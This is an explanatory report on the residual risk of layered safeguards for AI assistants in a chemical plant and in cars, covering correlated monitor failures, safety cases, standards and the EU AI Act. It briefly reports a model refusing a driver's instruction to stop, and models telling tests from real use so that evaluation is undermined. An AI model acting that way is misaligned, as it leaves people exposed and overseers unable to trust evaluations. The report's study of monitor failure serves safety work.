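At the chemical plant, an uncertainty monitor and an engineer may both check an isolation procedure before a technician reads it. The technician's safety depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards have acted. Knowing how often each safeguard works by itself isn't enough to calculate this risk, because safeguards tend to miss the same errors.

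### Why multiplying gives the wrong answer

Suppose a monitor stops 80% of the maintenance assistant's ten dangerous answers a year and a reviewer catches 80% of the rest, which leaves

10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

This assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching errors the monitor missed as at catching errors in general. If the reviewer catches only 40% of what the monitor misses, the result is

10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2

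Both figures exceed the managers' limit of 0.1, and testing the two safeguards separately wouldn't show which is correct. A reviewer who catches 90% of the eight errors the monitor stops and 40% of the two it misses still catches 80% of the ten overall (7.2 + 0.8 = 8).

Two safeguards can fail together without influencing each other, simply because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose a third of the dangerous errors are hard, and each safeguard misses 60% of those and none of the others. Each misses 20% of all errors. But both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the hard ones, which is 12% of the total, or 1.2 a year. In general,

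probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + C

where m₁ and m₂ are the two average miss rates and C is the covariance, which measures how far the two safeguards find the same errors hard. Here C is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. If the errors that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other, C is negative and the pair does better than multiplication suggests. Reliability engineers have studied this for decades in other software, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) refers to a model of such coincident failures by Littlewood and Miller.

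If 1% of the dangerous errors come from an out-of-date drawing that every safeguard relies on, those errors alone reach the managers' limit of 0.1 a year, however many safeguards the plant adds.

The gap can be much wider in other industries. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, observes that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates around one in a billion. Starting from 97% accuracy, reaching that rate would take eleven safeguards that each stop 80% of errors and fail independently.

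The table divides the 1.2 dangerous answers among the plant's four hazards, assuming that the monitor and reviewer do equally well on each.

| Hazard | Left per year | Limit per year | Further cut needed | A different kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit | 0.48 | 0.02 | 24-fold | Software inserts the register's value |
| Isolation steps | 0.36 | 0.01 | 36-fold | Software displays an approved procedure word for word |
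| Seal material | 0.24 | 0.04 | 6-fold | The assistant answers only for chemicals on the manufacturer's chart |
| Inspection interval | 0.12 | 0.03 | 4-fold | Software inserts the interval from the inspection schedule |

The plant could also block questions about pressure limits and isolation steps. That would leave 0.36 dangerous answers a year, which is still too many, so the other two hazards would need their extra checks anyway.

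### Do models, monitors and reviewers fail on the same cases?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a plant that upgrades both its assistant and its checking model may make them more likely to share mistakes.

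Voting among models can fail because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

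The evidence on whether models from different companies make the same mistakes is less complete. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions out of 46 that all four models tested got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude showed no statistically significant tendency to choose the same wrong answer, but that comparison covered only 12 shared errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* had models judge the actions of AI agents and reproduced an earlier finding that models from different companies agree on most of the cases they both get wrong.

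Giving the checker better information may not be enough. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. The jury still upgraded 12 of a DeepSeek model's 16 analyses that people had labelled incorrect, and all ten of QwQ-32B's incorrect analyses. The samples are small, and people who saw the same material agreed with one another only moderately.

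There is less direct evidence about people and monitors, but it gives no reason to assume that their errors are independent. Detectors in the label audits tended to miss the same objects as annotators, and radiologists did worse when the AI overlooked a cancer.

A check that uses different evidence is more likely to fail on different cases, though it may not catch many errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a layer of fixed rules that missed 52.9% of the cases in one collection. The plant therefore has to measure how well reviewers catch errors that got past the monitor. If two such errors occur a year, reviewers must catch 95% of them to meet the limit of 0.1 a year. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/n rule, they would have to catch 60 in a row. Collecting 60 real errors would take 30 years, so engineers would have to invent most of them, using the real ones as patterns.

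### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety argument, also called a safety case, connects measurements like these to a conclusion. It consists of a claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence, and the doubts that could defeat it. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. An argument about the plant's relief valves might look like this:

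- **Claim:** Technicians receive at most 0.02 dangerously high pressure limits a year.
- **Reason:** Software blocks any value that differs from the equipment register.
- **Evidence:** The software blocked all 150 wrong values that engineers inserted.
- **Doubts:** The register may be out of date, a technician may mistype the valve number, and real errors may not resemble the inserted ones.

Checking every installed valve against its register entry would largely settle the doubt about the register. Requiring the technician to scan a tag on the valve would reduce typing errors. If nobody can resolve a doubt, the engineers should state it in the argument and weaken the claim accordingly.

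Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines defeaters that a language model wrote for two existing safety arguments. A useful defeater identifies what is wrong, where in the argument it applies and why it matters. One defeater for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system identified a claim that relied entirely on the monitors that detect stray particles, which meant that a fault in the monitors could defeat the whole system. Another, for a car's cruise control, only called a "black box" system uncertain and didn't identify the claim affected.

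Experts may disagree about which doubts are good. Two safety experts rated every defeater from 0 to 2 on each of the three points. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts' agreement scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the lowest case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, but both gave mostly top ratings, so chance alone would have produced about 43 agreements. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the experts' ratings, and its F1 score averaged 0.84. The software makes the ratings more consistent but doesn't show which expert was right. An assessor should ask at least two people to attack a safety argument separately and keep the doubts that only one of them raises.

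### A safety argument for a language model in a car

Feakins and colleagues built a safety argument for a language model that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle control. Its top-level claim concerns the feature's safety within the vehicle and a defined area of use. They then considered two causes of one hazard, delayed steering. The model might not act as the driver intends, which they treated as a value alignment problem, or its command might arrive too late.

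| Part of the argument | Intended support | State |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker selects a suitable model | Evidence from the developer and from tests in the vehicle | Largely untested |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning correct its behaviour | Tests on driving commands, then further training | Incomplete, because the tested models made consistent errors |
| A safety monitor guards against bad commands | Guardrails around the model | Incomplete, because it is unclear how the monitor would work |
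| Commands arrive in time | Faster hardware, choice of model and continuous testing | Incomplete, because most models were too slow and transcription was unreliable |

The tests on Talk2Drive show why the missing monitor matters. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, a driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech-recognition software returned an empty text and the system chose to change to the left lane. In another run, the software transcribed an English request about leaving a car park as Welsh, and the system still issued a parking command. A monitor should have asked the driver to repeat the request in both cases, even though the parking command was the expected one.

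The evidence on whether the models choose the right command is weak in another way. The four models' choices matched Talk2Drive's keyword rules for 57% to 70% of the 30 commands. But those rules map "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so a model whose choice differs may be right. Feakins and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

Testing thirty commands can disprove some claims but can't establish them. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused an instruction to stop, which is enough to disprove any claim that the car always obeys such instructions. The argument also covers just two causes of one hazard. Feakins and colleagues say that future work must address others, including hallucinations. Hallucinations would need their own branch of the argument, with evidence about invented roads, wrong transcripts and the rest of the hazard list.

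### What the car standards ask for

Engineers following ISO 21448 identify the conditions that make a properly working vehicle misjudge a situation, test known and unexpected scenarios, consider foreseeable misuse by drivers, and keep monitoring vehicles in use. Feakins and colleagues base their argument about delay on this standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles, including how to specify and check data, set safety requirements for a model, and monitor it in operation. Neither document sets a single accuracy figure at which every system counts as safe, so each carmaker has to justify its own.

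ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. Feakins and colleagues list five methods it suggests: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. A carmaker that rents a model can't easily use reward modelling, which means training the model further towards preferred behaviour. The carmaker can specify values in the model's written instructions, but nobody has established how well this works in safety-critical use.

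### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's examples include AI safety components in transport infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery. Five points in the Act's current text, which the Commission publishes article by article, matter most here.

*Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from, how they labelled them and what gaps remain. The qualification is realistic, since the label audits found many unlabelled objects.

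Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life and makes the provider declare that level in the instructions for use, but it doesn't set a number. A supplier could declare 98% accuracy for the maintenance assistant without revealing that one in 20 of its wrong answers is dangerous, so the buyer has to ask separately for the rate of dangerous errors.

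**Human oversight.** Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since the physicians in the ChatGPT trial did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting how design and context cause the bias.

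**Monitoring.** Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign competent overseers, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep logs for at least six months. The plant should keep its logs much longer, because if dangerous answers occurred at the plant's limit of one in ten years, a six-month log would have only a 5% chance of containing one.

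**Incidents.** *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's recitals describe serious incidents in terms of actual harm, such as death or serious damage to property. Providers therefore don't have to report a false set pressure that an engineer catches before it causes harm.

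None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Most of these rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

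The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes systems intended solely to assist users, and the provider determines the intended purpose. The maintenance assistant would therefore probably not be high-risk if its supplier sold it only as an aid for technicians, even though a missing isolation step could kill someone. Engineers should use the plant's hazard analysis, not the legal category, to decide how carefully to check the assistant.

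EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for AI with a safety function in machines will move from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must still reflect the Act's main duties, including those on data, monitoring and incidents. The high-risk requirements apply less directly to aircraft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain rules under civil aviation law. Aircraft developers must look to those rules, and to practices such as runtime assurance, for specific instructions.

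### Learning from near misses

Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Operators therefore need to keep collecting evidence after release. Injuries should be too rare to provide much evidence, but near misses, such as a dangerous answer that a reviewer stops, are far more common. For each near miss, the plant should record the question, the passages retrieved, the answer, the versions of the model and documents, and which safeguards caught or missed the error.

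These records can create false confidence, because they leave out the errors that got past everything. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. Suppose 100 dangerous errors occur over ten years, and the monitor and a reviewer who can't see its flags each catch 80. If their failures are independent, they catch 64 of the same errors, and the estimate is

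80 × 80 / 64 = 100

The two lists contain 96 different errors, so the engineers correctly conclude that four got through. With the shared failures in the earlier example, the lists would have 72 errors in common, and the estimated total would fall to 80 × 80 / 72 = 89. The lists would contain 88 different errors, so the engineers would conclude that about one had got through, when the true number is 12.

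Someone outside the usual review has to compare a random sample of released answers with the original documents to look for errors the review missed. Failures of testing and monitoring are also easy to overlook across the industry. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) attributes 10% of the incidents in its dataset to such failures but describes this as a substantial undercount, because court documents and regulatory filings rarely record that a test failed.

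### Detecting change

Operators also have to notice when a system encounters something new. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, calls for an "outer loop" in which people and software detect novelties, collect data on them, then retrain and revalidate the system. The detection will be imperfect because, as the National Academies explain, neural networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network that learned to recognise valves by shape may ignore the colour of their tags and so miss a new colour code. At the plant, ordinary software can catch many changes more reliably by flagging equipment numbers, chemicals and document revisions that were absent from the last round of tests.

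Changes in use can also spoil calibration. In a random sample of 400 answers labelled "95% certain", about 20 should be wrong. The number will vary by chance, usually between 11 and 29, so 35 wrong answers would be a good reason to recalibrate the score and review its threshold. The sample has to include answers that nobody flagged.

A new version of the supplier's model requires the most work. The plant's contract should require notice of new versions, and the plant should keep the old version running until the new one passes. Engineers need to repeat the private tests, check the uncertainty threshold and retrain any probe. They can save time by judging only the new answers that differ from old ones already judged correct. If 300 of 3,000 answers differ, judging those costs about $1,200 instead of $12,000. But they must also recheck any old answer whose source document has changed.

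### When to withdraw the system

The managers should write the criteria for withdrawal before release, while nobody has an incident to explain away. One dangerous answer that reaches a technician should suspend the assistant for that type of question. At exactly 0.1 such answers a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%

so a single case could be bad luck. Waiting for a second would be a poor rule, however. If the true rate were 1.2 a year, twelve times the limit, two or more would occur in only about a third of years.

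The managers could also suspend the assistant before a technician receives a dangerous answer, for example if reviewers miss a seeded error of a kind they must always catch, if the register is unavailable, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. A sudden rise in near misses should also trigger a suspension. If near misses average ten a year, 18 or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 70. Technicians need the approved documents and enough practice to work without the assistant during a suspension. The assistant should return only after engineers have found the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

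### Evidence an assessor should ask for

- A list of dangerous false outputs, with a limit for each and the reasons for it
- The rate of dangerous errors before safeguards, with the number of tests and how closely they resemble real use
- Records of where the data and documents came from, and the results of independent audits
- Each safeguard's catch rate on errors that the earlier safeguards missed
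- A list of the models, records, sensors and data that the safeguards share
- The slowest response times, and what happens when a deadline passes
- Reviewers' results on seeded errors, and the time and authority they have
- The safety argument, including the doubts that nobody has resolved
- Near-miss records and audits of randomly chosen answers
- Test results for the exact version in use, and the written criteria for withdrawing it
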